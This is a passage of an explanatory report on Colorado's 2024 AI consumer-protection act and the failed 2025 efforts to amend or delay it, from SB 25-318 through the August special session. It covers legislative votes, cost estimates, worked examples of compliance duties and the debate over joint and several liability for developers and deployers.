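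The bill narrowed the right to appeal to decisions based on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. Even then, a person could not appeal if someone else had already got the only job or apartment, or if the opportunity had a preset end date. These limits addressed Nordmark's fear of thousands of appeals from rejected job applicants. But companies still had to hear the appeals themselves, although the June 2024 letter had promised to send them to the attorney general. In a small win for public-interest groups, the bill no longer let companies refuse an appeal by arguing that it was against the consumer's interest.

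Businesses fared worst on the right to cure. Industry wanted 90 days, but the bill offered a defense only to companies that fixed a violation within seven days of discovering it through testing or internal review, and only if the violation was inadvertent, did not result from negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers. The company also had to comply with the rest of the act and a recognized risk framework. The defense in the 2024 act had no seven-day limit and no cap on the number of people affected. Under the bill, a careful company that needed eight days could still have faced a lawsuit, so Rodriguez was too optimistic in assuring Colorado Politics that for companies working in good faith "there is no 'come after you'".

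The bill would have started most of the duties on January 1, 2027, eleven months later than the 2024 act. The requirements for consumer notices, corrections and appeals would have started on May 1, 2026, but the attorney general could not have investigated violations or enforced the law until January 1, 2027. Nobody could therefore have forced companies to meet those requirements for the first eight months.

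### An 80-employee lender

Suppose a nonbank lender with 80 employees makes personal loans. It buys a scoring tool from a vendor and does not modify it or let anyone train it on the lender's records. The tool scores each applicant, and a loan officer looks at the score and the file before deciding.

Under the 2024 act, the lender was too big for the small-deployer exemption. From February 1, 2026, it would have owed the duty of care and needed a risk management program, an impact assessment and a website statement. It would also have had to review the tool at least once a year to check that it was not causing discrimination, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. A rejected applicant would have received the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal.

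Under SB 25-318, the loan officer's review could have exempted the lender from most of these duties. If the officer really considered the data and could overrule the score, the tool would not have been the principal basis for the decision, and the lender would not have needed a risk program or impact assessment, or had to handle corrections and appeals. With fewer than 100 employees, the lender also would not have needed the website statement, provided it shared any suitable assessment from the vendor.

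The lender would still have had to send both notices. Before the decision, applicants would have learned which company made the tool, what it measured and how. If the lender turned them down, they would have learned within 30 days how far the score had contributed and which data had hurt them. However, if their income was wrong in the file, the act would not have given them a right to correct it or to appeal. They would have received a better explanation than under the 2024 act but had less recourse.

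The lender might also have struggled to write the notices. The bill exempted developers whose scores were consumer reports under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, if they complied with that act. If Elena's score was such a report, the vendor did not have to give the lender any documentation under the Colorado act, but the lender still had to describe the tool's method or stop using it. Such a lender would have had good reason to prefer the industry's proposal, which exempted creditors.

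If the loan officer had merely approved whatever the tool recommended, Elena would have had the right, from May 2026, to correct her data and to appeal if the error had led to her rejection. Oddly, she would have lost both rights on January 1, 2027, when the exemption for small deployers began. The bill's cross-references leave it less clear whether the lender would have needed an impact assessment.

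### The reception

Public-interest members of the task force were unhappy with the bill but did not reject it. Scherer told The Colorado Sun that industry had gotten nearly all the changes it wanted, but that the law's foundation was "still there" and "still strong". He thought the bill might be the best his side could get. Krishnamurthy saw nothing in it for people who wanted more accountability for algorithms, but was glad that a law would remain. Gedye called the bill a "quintessential compromise bill".

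Business leaders were harsher. Bryan Leach, the chief executive of Ibotta, accused Rodriguez of abandoning the June 2024 letter and said the bill would substantially raise costs for small businesses. The bill did leave several of the letter's promises unkept, but his claim about small businesses is hard to reconcile with the thresholds, except for the fuller notices, which even a firm of 80 people would have had to send. Chris Erickson, a cofounder of the investment firm Range Ventures, made the more careful complaint that the relief would shrink over time and leave fairly small companies with much of the work.

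Some of the criticism came from public colleges and school groups, which told legislators that the law would burden them and that the negotiators had left them out. Rodriguez replied that they had never raised the issue with him.

The attorney general also objected. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the bill "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it in the time left. He wanted deployers to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions and thought developers should be responsible for impact assessments. He warned that enforcing the bill's rules against so many different deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. A year earlier, his office had worried that the original bill had too few guardrails. Rodriguez now lacked the support of the official who would have to enforce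 the law and of much of the industry it would regulate.

### The hearing of May 5

The bill had its only hearing on Monday, May 5, before the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee, two days before adjournment. By then Rodriguez had more or less given up on his own text. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025), he handed out a replacement, amendment L.017. It was a "strike below" amendment, which replaces a bill's entire contents. The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reported that he hinted he would drop all the bill's changes and only delay the start of the 2024 act from February to April 2026.

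The new date was April 14, according to The Colorado Sun. The 2026 session would open on January 14, so legislators would have had three months to pass another amendment before the act took effect, instead of less than three weeks.

Nine witnesses testified, and none supported the bill. Five opposed it, four of them representing the Colorado Technology Association (including Nordmark) and one representing the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Three witnesses, from TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association, wanted amendments. Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral. *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, mentions testimony in favor, but the official record lists no such witness.

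Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, said that Colorado was still the only state with such a law and asked the committee to delay the start date to the end of 2026. Rodriguez asked her whether his bill was at least an improvement. She said her board had considered this, and that if it had thought the bill was better, the association would have asked for amendments instead of opposing it. Her answer is surprising, because the bill removed the duty of care and exempted many of the state's employers from much of the act, but it makes more sense if the association expected to get a long delay without accepting the bill.

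Ruthie Barko of TechNet complained that "substantial factor" was still too vague. TechNet's members had hoped to limit the term to decisions that no human reviewed. The bill applied roughly that limit to the most expensive duties, but not to the notices. Barko also objected to the seven-day cure period and to weak protection for trade secrets.

Jenifer Waller, president of the bankers' association, worried that the bill would hamper fraud detection. She said that credit card fraud had reached $275 million the previous year and that banks would have to notify a customer each time they blocked a suspicious payment. The bill excluded anti-fraud tools only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and it counted banking transactions among financial services. Her concern was therefore valid, but she overstated it when she said the bill would cover every card transaction.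 A decision still had to have a material legal or similarly significant effect, which blocking a payment for groceries would rarely have, though freezing an account might well have qualified.

Forseth, by contrast, said labor and its allies had given industry "90% of what they wanted", and it was still not enough because technology companies could not agree on how the state should regulate them. Meanwhile, workers and consumers did not know when companies were using AI on them.

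After the testimony, Rodriguez decided not to offer his replacement. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, then proposed amendment L.014, which would have delayed the act until January 1, 2027. It failed 3-4, with the committee's three Republicans in favor and its four Democrats, including Rodriguez, against. Less than a minute later, Rodriguez moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely. One Republican, Larry Liston, joined the Democrats, and the motion passed 5-2, ending the 51-minute hearing.

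### Why Rodriguez gave up

The bill was late. Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology company Honor and a task force member, called it a "last minute, poorly executed patch" in a message to The Colorado Sun. The drafting partly supports him. Besides the rights that would have lapsed after eight months, the text contained one-day gaps, because some exemptions ended before March 31 and their replacements began on April 1. The legislature's nonpartisan analysts described their first estimate of the bill's cost, in Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025), as preliminary "due to time constraints". Cost to the state was not the obstacle. The final version of the note, issued three months after the bill died, found that the bill would have saved about $72,000 in the first year, mainly because the courts' probation software would no longer have counted as high-risk.

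Lack of time explains little of the failure to agree. The two sides had been in talks since the previous summer, and Rodriguez told the committee that he had realized "a couple of weeks ago" that the bill was not reaching a consensus. He introduced it anyway, hoping for a late breakthrough. The bill was late largely because the talks had failed. Lack of time also does not explain his vote against Baisley's amendment, which required only a change of date and would have given everyone another session to negotiate.

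Forseth's explanation, that industry was divided, has some support. The Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill outright, while TechNet, its partner in the December proposals, asked for amendments. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) shows that Amazon's lobbyists also registered as seeking amendments. The bill gave these companies different reasons to object, since it moved work from companies that made AI to companies that used it. But their demands were mostly compatible. A bank's request for a fraud exemption did not conflict with a software company's request for a longer cure period, and nobody in business seems to have asked for stricter rules. Division could have made a deal harder to negotiate, but it does not explain why no business group at the hearing would support the bill.

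Opponents' unwillingness to settle explains more of the withdrawal. According to Rodriguez, the technology side wanted to exclude deployers and remove employment from the law entirely, which would have eliminated much of its substance. Some opponents, whom he called "agents of chaos", wanted a full repeal. Opponents could hold out because the attorney general was publicly recommending a year's delay, and Scherer thought that industry also felt "buoyed by their power in D.C.". A year later, shortly before the legislature replaced the act, Rodriguez blamed its fate on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent to influence AI policy (Woodruff, 2026, *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*). Money may well have strengthened their position, but the prospect of a delay would have been reason enough to refuse this bill.

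Rodriguez said on the day he withdrew the bill that "both sides were not happy with" it. This is true, but the companies' opposition did more to stop the bill. Labor was neutral and Scherer was close to resigned, while the largest group of witnesses opposed the bill outright. Companies had legitimate complaints about the notices, the cure period and the lost federal exemptions. If they had still preferred the bill to the 2024 act, Rodriguez could probably have taken it to the Senate floor despite the coalition's disappointment.

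The sponsor most likely refused the longer delay because the February date was the only pressure he had left. A start in April 2026 would have kept that pressure on during the next session, whereas a start in January 2027 would have let business wait through that entire session. He told the committee that he would keep working with the groups after the session, but they would now have to do so with the act due to take effect as written. The vote appeared to catch Polis off guard, and later that day he joined Weiser and other Democrats in asking legislators to reconsider.

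## The attempt to postpone the law through another bill, May 2025

On May 5, Polis and Weiser wrote to legislators, asking them to "take action now" and delay the act until January 2027. Four other Democrats signed the letter: U.S. Senator Michael Bennet, U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, and Denver Mayor Mike Johnston. They sent it hours after Rodriguez withdrew SB 25-318, according to The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025).

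None of the six could vote in the legislature, but they included the governor and both Democrats running to succeed him in 2026, Bennet and Weiser. Companies that wanted more time could expect some sympathy from whichever candidate won the nomination.

The signers wrote that a pause would let consumer advocates, businesses "and other states" work out a "balanced, future-ready framework". But similar bills had already failed in two other states. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed one in March, The Colorado Sun noted, and Lamont's veto threat had stopped Connecticut's a year earlier.

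Legislators had almost no way to grant the request. Monday, May 5, was the last day they could introduce a new bill and still pass it before adjournment on Wednesday. The House finished work at about 5 p.m. that day, and the Senate had moved on to a long debate on another bill. The Denver Gazette reported that no options for a delay remained in the 2025 session. Supporters then considered adding the delay to a bill that was already moving.

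### Senate Bill 25-322

Supporters of a delay chose SB 25-322, a bill about how the attorney general handles discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, in consumer protection lawsuits. Senator Jeff Bridges had presented it to a committee on Monday as a clarification of the attorney general's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-322* (2025). The Senate passed it 35-0 on Tuesday, May 6, and the House Finance Committee sent it to the full House that afternoon by 11-2. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) lists Titone as making the motion. Representatives William Lindstedt and Yara Zokaie, both Democrats, also voted yes, but six hours later all three were arguing over the bill.

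Colorado's constitution limits a bill to one subject, which must be expressed in its title. The title of SB 25-322 covered the attorney general's management of consumer protection claims, but only "in relation to discovery requests" during litigation. Lindstedt's *House Floor Amendment* proposed to delete that restriction. A delay to the AI act could arguably have fit under the broader title, because the act was a consumer protection law that the attorney general enforced. The fit was loose, because a company has to write an impact assessment whether or not anyone brings a claim against it.

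The rest of Lindstedt's amendment would have delayed most of the act from February 1, 2026 to January 1, 2027. The delay would have applied to the duty of care, developers' documentation, risk programs, impact assessments, and the notices and explanations about consequential decisions.

The amendment kept the original date of February 2026 for businesses to start telling people that they were dealing with an AI system, although news reports described it as a delay of the whole act. It would also have required businesses to say that the system was "the principal basis for a consequential decision". Read literally, this would have made a store's chatbot tell customers something false whenever they asked about a delivery. Lindstedt presumably meant to require this statement only where it was true, but the text did not say so.

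Word of the plan may have spread before the debate. IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in SB 25-322 in the hours beforehand, according to *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a Denver Post article reprinted by Government Technology. IBM and Motorola could have had another reason to register, since the bill's official summary also refers to exempting some critical information technology equipment from the state's right-to-repair law.

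### The night of May 6

The Colorado House debates and amends a bill at "second reading", when all the members sit as a "committee of the whole" and usually decide by voice vote. The House must then adopt the committee's report. Before it does, members can propose amendments to the report that would reverse what the committee has just done, and the votes on these are recorded. The final vote, or third reading, comes on a later day.

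Since the session ended on Wednesday, the House had to finish the second reading of SB 25-322, including the report, by midnight on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the bill would still have needed the House's final vote and the Senate's agreement to the changes.

At about 10:20 p.m., House Majority Leader Monica Duran, a Democrat, got permission to limit the debate to one hour, according to Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025). House leaders usually use this limit when Republicans are trying to block a bill by prolonging debate, but this time the opponents were Democrats.

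Lindstedt then offered his amendment. Colorado Politics credits it to Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, but the official text carries Lindstedt's name, and Government Technology reports that Bird spoke in support. Titone talked for most of the hour. She proposed delaying the act only to April 14, 2026, the date Rodriguez had planned to propose but dropped the day before. The House rejected her proposal.

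Zokaie had more success with an amendment that replaced the bill's "safety clause" with a "petition clause". A safety clause lets a bill take effect as soon as the governor signs it and protects it from a referendum. A petition clause gives opponents 90 days after adjournment to collect signatures for a referendum, though doing so is expensive. If the delay's opponents had collected enough, the delay could not have taken effect unless voters approved it in November 2026, nine months after the AI act was due to start.

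The debate ended after 11:30 p.m., and the House passed the amended bill on a voice vote. The time limit was meant to force this vote, and Lindstedt won it, but the House still had to adopt the report.

Duran moved to "call the question", which would have blocked any amendments to the report, but her motion failed, 30-34. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025), Zokaie then moved to change the report to show that the bill had lost. The amendment failed, 18-46. At 11:52 p.m. the House rejected a second amendment, 12-52. The Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025) lists Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the 2024 act with Titone, among those voting no.

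Zokaie and Titone were losing these votes badly, but each one used up several minutes. Titone was talking through a third amendment at 11:59 when Duran interrupted her and asked to carry the remaining business over to Wednesday.

Speaker Julie McCluskie explained the next day that House leaders could not let the debate run past midnight because Tuesday's sitting would then have continued into the 120th and last day of the session. The House's session would have ended when it adjourned that night, with more than a dozen other bills still awaiting final decisions. She said she had consulted legal staff before acting. House Republicans protested that Titone had suffered "a hostile eviction", although stopping her at 11:59 gave her what she wanted. SB 25-322 had missed its deadline, so the discovery provisions that every senator had supported failed along with the delay.

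The vote on Duran's motion probably mattered most. At least 15 of the 34 members who voted against cutting off amendments later voted against declaring the bill lost. Some of them may have wanted the delay but disliked silencing their colleagues, or not realized how little time was left. If three of the 34 had voted the other way, the motion would have passed, and the House would probably have adopted the report before midnight.

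### The arguments for and against waiting until 2027

Lindstedt told the House that "cooler heads must prevail". He said school districts, businesses, universities and the state's congressional delegation had all told legislators to get the rules right, and that legislators had failed to do so that year. He wanted a delay "so people don't lose their jobs", according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025).

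The fear about jobs came at least partly from companies that told legislators the act could force them to move operations out of Colorado. Companies have a reason to say this about a law they dislike, and legislators could not easily tell which companies meant it.

Lindstedt's better argument was about timing. Because the 2026 session would open so close to February 1, a hospital or a school district would have had to spend the autumn preparing for rules that the governor, the attorney general and the sponsors all said they wanted to change. Some of the money spent on those preparations would have been wasted even if the act was a good one.

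Titone answered that the two sides could negotiate over the summer and have a bill ready by January. She thought keeping the February date would make them work harder, while a delay would lead to more delays and leave large technology companies without substantial oversight. If companies kept getting more time, she said, they would "try to repeal the law" because they could profit that way.

She also complained that leaders in the AI industry had started calling legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez killed his bill. That timing is decent evidence that the deadline got their attention, but weaker evidence that keeping it would produce an agreement, since it had already been in place for a year without producing one.

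Titone said companies had already "had a lot of time" to work out how to comply, a remark that Denver7's *In the final hours of the 2025 legislative session, state lawmakers push* (2025) also reported. She was partly right, since companies had known the act's text since May 2024 and could have started listing the systems it covered. But Weiser's office was waiting for the legislature before writing its rules, so companies could not yet know everything the state would require.

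Titone had also offered a delay, so she and Lindstedt disagreed mainly about its length. Her date, like Rodriguez's, would have forced legislators to decide during the 2026 session. Lindstedt's would have let them end that session in May without a deal and still have more than seven months before companies had to comply. Under either date, the 2026 session would have been the last regular one before the act took effect, so his version kept some pressure on the negotiators, but it also left more room for another last-minute request for time.

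Titone's prediction was fairly accurate. The legislature postponed the act that August to June 30, 2026, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported, and repealed it the following spring. She had blocked the delay in May, but holding to the February date then did not save the act.

### Pressure for a special session

The legislature adjourned on May 7 with the February 1, 2026 date still in place. Rodriguez told reporters that he would bring the interested groups together again within a few weeks. He said the difficulty had been balancing innovation with consumer protection, and added, "I don't think that extending the date would've changed any of that". His remarks appear in KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025).

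Legislators could still postpone the act before February 1, either at the start of the next regular session in January or in a special session. The Denver Gazette pointed out that they often rush through urgent fixes in the first days of a session, so a delay passed in January could reach the governor in time. That might have worked for a simple change of date, but companies would have had to prepare for the act without knowing whether the bill would pass.

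Within a week, Polis's office was openly considering a special session. His press secretary, Shelby Wieman, said that the legislature had failed to take meaningful action despite strong support for a delay from small businesses, school districts, universities and hospitals. She said the problem would "need to be addressed" and that a special session was one place to do it (Draplin, 2025, *Lawmakers make no revisions to Colorado artificial intelligence law*).

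Republican leaders were divided. Paul Lundeen, the Senate minority leader, wanted any special session to include the AI act. Rose Pugliese, his counterpart in the House, preferred to leave the work to a task force with more knowledge of the details. Titone also suggested that the 2024 task force could resume meeting.

The technology industry kept asking for a delay until 2027 after nearly winning one. In a May 19 letter, the Consumer Technology Association urged Polis to put that delay before a special session later that year (CTA, 2025). It said Colorado's approach to AI would probably affect the state's rating in its future scorecards. It also welcomed Polis's recent support for a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. A moratorium went well beyond a delay, but Polis's support for it was consistent with his view in the signing statement that the federal government should handle the issue.

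Polis might have found it hard to justify recalling the legislature for the AI act alone, but federal funding cuts soon gave him a second reason. Legislators had already been discussing returning to Denver if Congress cut Medicaid, which would have left a shortfall in the state budget. On July 4, President Donald Trump signed a tax and spending law that cut federal funding. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) reported that by July 23 Polis was considering a special session to respond to the federal law, which would also let him ask legislators to reconsider the AI act before February.

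## The August 2025 special session and the delay to June 30, 2026

On August 6, 2025, Polis called a special session of the legislature to start on August 21. The new federal tax law had cut Colorado's revenue by more than $1.2 billion for a budget year that had already begun, and his budget office now projected a deficit of $783 million. His executive order, *Call for the First Extraordinary Session of the Seventy-Fifth General Assembly* (2025), listed eleven subjects: seven on fiscal matters, two on health care, one on food assistance and, last, the AI act.

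Polis worded this item as "adjustments and reductions to the fiscal and implementation impacts" of the act on businesses and on state and local governments. The wording tied the act to the budget and was broad enough to cover anything from a new start date to a repeal. Elsewhere in the order, he asked legislators to make the act simpler and cheaper while still protecting consumers, and to consider allowing more time.

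Rodriguez, who controlled the Senate's calendar as majority leader, did not want to debate the act in August. He called the subject "distracting" and too "messy" for a short session, according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025), and had come to believe that the people asking for changes only wanted "to kill my policy". He wanted to negotiate through the autumn and introduce a bill on the first day of the January session. He was right that a few days in August were unlikely to settle disagreements that a year of talks had not, but the January session would open only 18 days before businesses had to comply, the problem Lindstedt had raised in May.

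### What the act would cost the state

Polis wrote in the order that the act would cost state agencies "near $5 million annually", and that they would need extra money in the current budget year because the act was due to take effect in February. Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session* reported that a state presentation estimated the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million. Even the higher figure was less than 1% of the deficit, so changing the act could do little to reduce it.

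Titone told Denver7 that the estimate stunned her because she remembered the legislature's nonpartisan analysts saying in 2024 that the bill needed no appropriation. She was right that the analysts had budgeted no money for any agency, but Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 24-205 Final Fiscal Note* (2024) warned that the act might increase state and local spending.

The governor's office replied that the act was not going to take effect for two fiscal years, and that budgeting so far ahead would have been unusual. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-008 Fiscal Note* (2025) gave a different reason. According to the note, the bill had not clearly applied to any existing state computer system in 2024. Most of the software that decided who got benefits followed rules written by people. Since then, vendors had added generative AI to many ordinary products that agencies used, and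 agencies disagreed about which of their systems the act covered.

The analysts' account is more convincing, since they wrote the 2024 estimate. It also somewhat supports the companies that had called the act vague. If state agencies with their own lawyers could not agree on whether the act covered their software, a medium-sized employer would probably have struggled too.

The courts had asked for seven positions for the act, but by August the legislature had funded only half a position, to handle probation software that gives people risk scores. The governor's office told Denver7 that the courts now expected costs of at least $1.4 million, twice their earlier estimate. The analysts calculated that repealing the act would save the state about $67,000 a year, but they counted only money that the legislature had already budgeted, so their calculation does not refute Polis's figure of $5 million.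 Polis did not itemize that figure in his order, so legislators could not tell from the order how much of the $5 million depended on a broad reading of the act.

### Four bills

Legislators introduced four bills on the act when the session opened. Democrats led the two that had a chance of passing, although HB 25B-1008 also had a Republican sponsor, Senator Lisa Frizell. Only Republicans sponsored the other two.

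| Bill and main sponsors | What would happen to the 2024 act | When a developer would be liable for discrimination | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 25B-004 (Rodriguez, Titone, Bacon) | Replaced with disclosures and a right to correct data | Jointly with the deployer, unless the deployer misused the system | February 1, 2026 |
| HB 25B-1008 (Lindstedt, Carter, Amabile, Frizell) | Replaced with existing law and a chatbot notice | When someone could establish a violation of existing law | January 1, 2027 |
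| HB 25B-1009 (Weinberg) | Kept, but only for employment and public safety | As in the 2024 act | August 1, 2027 |
| SB 25B-008 (Baisley) | Repealed | Only for intentional or knowing conduct | January 1, 2026 |

Rodriguez's bill, *Senate Bill 25B-004*, the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act", dropped the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the appeals, and relied on disclosure instead. A landlord using software to screen tenants would have had to tell each applicant beforehand who made the software, its name and version, and at what stage the landlord would use it. Within 30 days of using the software, the landlord would have had to list the kinds and sources of personal information it had used and the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced its output. The applicant could have seen the data and corrected errors.

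The vendor would have had to give the landlord an analysis of whether the software risked breaking consumer protection or discrimination law, and say what it had done about those risks. The Colorado Sun reported that this was meant to move some of the work from schools, local governments and companies that used AI to the developers.

The bill required less paperwork for each system but covered more systems. It applied to any computational process that used statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if someone used the result to "assist, inform, or replace" human judgment. To be covered, a system only had to inform or influence a decision about a job, a loan or another of the act's eight subjects. The bill also had no exemption for small businesses. A shop with ten employees that used a résumé-scoring tool would have had to send every applicant the list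 of 20 characteristics. It would not have needed an impact assessment, but it probably did not need one under the 2024 act either.

In the ACLU of Colorado's account of a press conference, Rodriguez called the bill "a culmination of the feedback from two years of working on policy". The bill did reflect feedback from public-interest groups, which had always cared most about notices and explanations. Industry had asked for fewer disclosures and a narrower definition of the systems covered, and the bill included neither.

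The industry-backed bill, House Bill 25B-1008, was based on the argument that existing law was enough. It provided that the design or use of an AI system could create liability under the state's consumer protection and anti-discrimination acts, to the extent that someone could establish a violation. Only the attorney general could have enforced the consumer protection part, but people could have filed discrimination complaints against developers with the state's civil rights division.

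The bill's main new requirement was that consumers be told when they were talking to a machine. A company would have had to tell them in advance if the system communicated with people in order to provide or deny a job, a loan, housing or another listed service. For other systems that a person might mistake for a human, the developer would have had to disclose this only if asked. Neither rule would have covered a program that ranked job applications without communicating with applicants. Rejected applicants would have kept their rights under discrimination law but would not have learned that they had a reason to use them, which is the problem Scherer had described in 2024.

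Lindstedt presented the bill as a "middle ground" that protected both consumers and the innovative economy, according to Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025). On disclosure, the bill was much closer to industry's position than to the other side's. It was tougher on vendors that sold AI to schools and government agencies. These vendors would have had to certify that their products complied and cover the public body's costs if the products did not.

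Representative Ron Weinberg's *House Bill 25B-1009* would have kept the structure of the 2024 act but removed most of the areas it covered, namely lending, housing, insurance, health care and education. It would have added public safety, which the 2024 act did not list. The bill would also have exempted businesses with either fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, as well as local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents.

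Baisley's repeal bill, Senate Bill 25B-008, declared that Colorado's bans on discrimination applied regardless of the technology used. A technology company would have been liable only if it intentionally discriminated, directed the discrimination or knowingly helped. This would have protected a vendor that sold a hiring tool without knowing it was biased. It might also have discouraged vendors from testing their tools for bias, which the 2024 act gave them a reason to do.

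### The first votes

Both Republican bills died on August 21. A Senate committee spent about ten minutes on Baisley's bill. A motion to advance it failed 2-3, and the committee then postponed it indefinitely with the votes reversed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025). *Bill Summary For HB25B-1009* (2025) shows that a House committee postponed Weinberg's bill at his request.

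The House Business Affairs and Labor Committee voted 8-5 to advance HB 25B-1008 the same day, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025). Andrew Wood of TechNet called the bill "still a big step in the right direction" from the 2024 act.

Rodriguez's bill cleared the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee 4-3 on party lines. *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 witnesses, of whom 26 supported the bill, including people from AARP, the AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports. Fourteen wanted amendments, three were opposed and two were neutral. No witness had supported his amending bill in May. Those asking for amendments in August included the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, an association of school executives, two offices of the governor's administration, and the Colorado Technology Association,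 which had opposed the May bill.

Rodriguez had therefore won back labor and the consumer groups and, for at least one day, moved some business groups from opposition to negotiation. It helped that the governor had put the act before legislators, because business groups that refused to negotiate now risked seeing a bill they disliked pass.

That risk shrank on Friday, August 22. According to Wilson, in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*, the House Appropriations Committee voted 8-3, with bipartisan support, to replace the contents of HB 25B-1008 with a delay of the 2024 act to October 2026. Lindstedt said that discussing the issue properly in a special session was "quite difficult". His cosponsor Michael Carter, a Democrat who also sat on Aurora's school board, said Aurora Public Schools expected to spend $1.5 million complying with the act, and that an October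 date would give schools the summer to prepare.

*Vote Summary HB25B-1008* (2025) records that Titone's proposal to use May 2026 instead of October failed 3-8. She said October gave "just too much slack", and that a negotiator with too much slack would walk away. She had made much the same argument in May 2025.

The change to the House bill weakened Rodriguez's bargaining position. Until Friday, a legislator who wanted to spare businesses the February start had to choose between two rewrites of the law. Now a bill that only delayed the law was on its way to the House floor, so industry could reject a rewrite it did not like.

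### Getting the Senate bill out of committee

SB 25B-004 also stalled on Friday, in the Senate Appropriations Committee. Democrats had a 4-3 majority there, so one defection could have blocked it. Rodriguez responded by removing Bridges from the committee and making other changes that gave Democrats a 5-2 majority. Bridges was the Democrat who chaired the legislature's budget committee. The Colorado Sun called it highly unusual to change a committee's membership mid-session, especially to pass a single bill.

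The bill was awkward for a committee trying to close a deficit. Its definition was so broad that it would have covered at least 19 state computer systems, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). The probation system alone affected about 71,000 people a year. The analysts assumed that 10% of them would challenge its findings and that each challenge would take 90 minutes, which comes to more than 10,000 hours of work a year, or six full-time positions.

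JBC Staff (2025), who advise the legislature's budget committee, estimated that the replacement bill, as amended by the first committee, would cost the state $4,780,668 in the current year and about $7.1 million in the next. Polis had asked for a cheaper act partly because the 2024 act might cost the state $5 million a year, but by these estimates the replacement would have cost more. The staff had little time and the estimates were rough. Even so, the estimates gave state agencies, like businesses, a financial reason to prefer a delay.

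The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on Sunday, August 24. On the floor that day, Rodriguez dropped the list of 20 personal characteristics, which critics had called unworkable. According to TSS Colorado's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, his new wording would have required deployers to give a general description and a list of the characteristics that most substantially influenced the decision, but only if the affected person asked.

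This was a sensible concession. The bill defined a personal characteristic to include a person's movements, preferences, reliability and any inference about a group they belonged to, so software with hundreds of inputs could have produced a list of 20 items that no rejected tenant could use. But people would have had to know enough to ask, although the advance notice would have helped with that.

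### Liability for developers and deployers

Colorado law ordinarily makes each defendant in a civil case pay only for its own percentage of the fault. As introduced, SB 25B-004 would have made an exception for AI systems. A system's developer and deployer would have been jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system "facilitated", so a person who won damages could have collected the whole amount from either one.

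The bill did not let people sue over a missing notice. The liability clause mattered for claims under other laws, such as a rejected applicant's discrimination claim against an employer.

Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the developer 5% at fault and the employer 95%. The table shows what happens under each rule, ignoring legal costs and assuming a developer that overpays can recover the excess from the employer if the employer has the money.

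| What the employer can pay | Rule | Applicant receives | Developer finally pays | Employer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its full share | Proportional fault | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Its full share | Joint and several | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| $40,000 | Proportional fault | $45,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | Joint and several | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Nothing | Proportional fault | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
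| Nothing | Joint and several | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

If the employer can pay, the developer bears the same final cost under both rules, although under joint liability it might first have to pay $100,000 and then seek $95,000 from the employer. If the employer is bankrupt, the developer owes 20 times as much under joint liability as under proportional fault. The rules therefore differ mostly over whether a slightly at-fault developer or a blameless applicant should bear the loss when a deployer cannot pay.

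Joint liability is appealing because the applicant has no control over the employer's choice of software or its finances. Rodriguez also argued that deployers might not know everything about the systems they bought, and that without the clause people would sue an employer for a bias that came from the vendor. At the August 21 hearing he asked Adams Price, who chaired the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if its system caused harm when a customer used it unmodified and as intended. Price answered that "someone should have liability", but not both companies, because a developer has no relationship with the consumer.

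Price's answer does not address the case Rodriguez described. If nobody modified the tool and the employer used it as the vendor intended, the vendor may well be the party most at fault, even if it never met the applicant. Its share might be 80%, in which case the choice of rule would matter much less to it.

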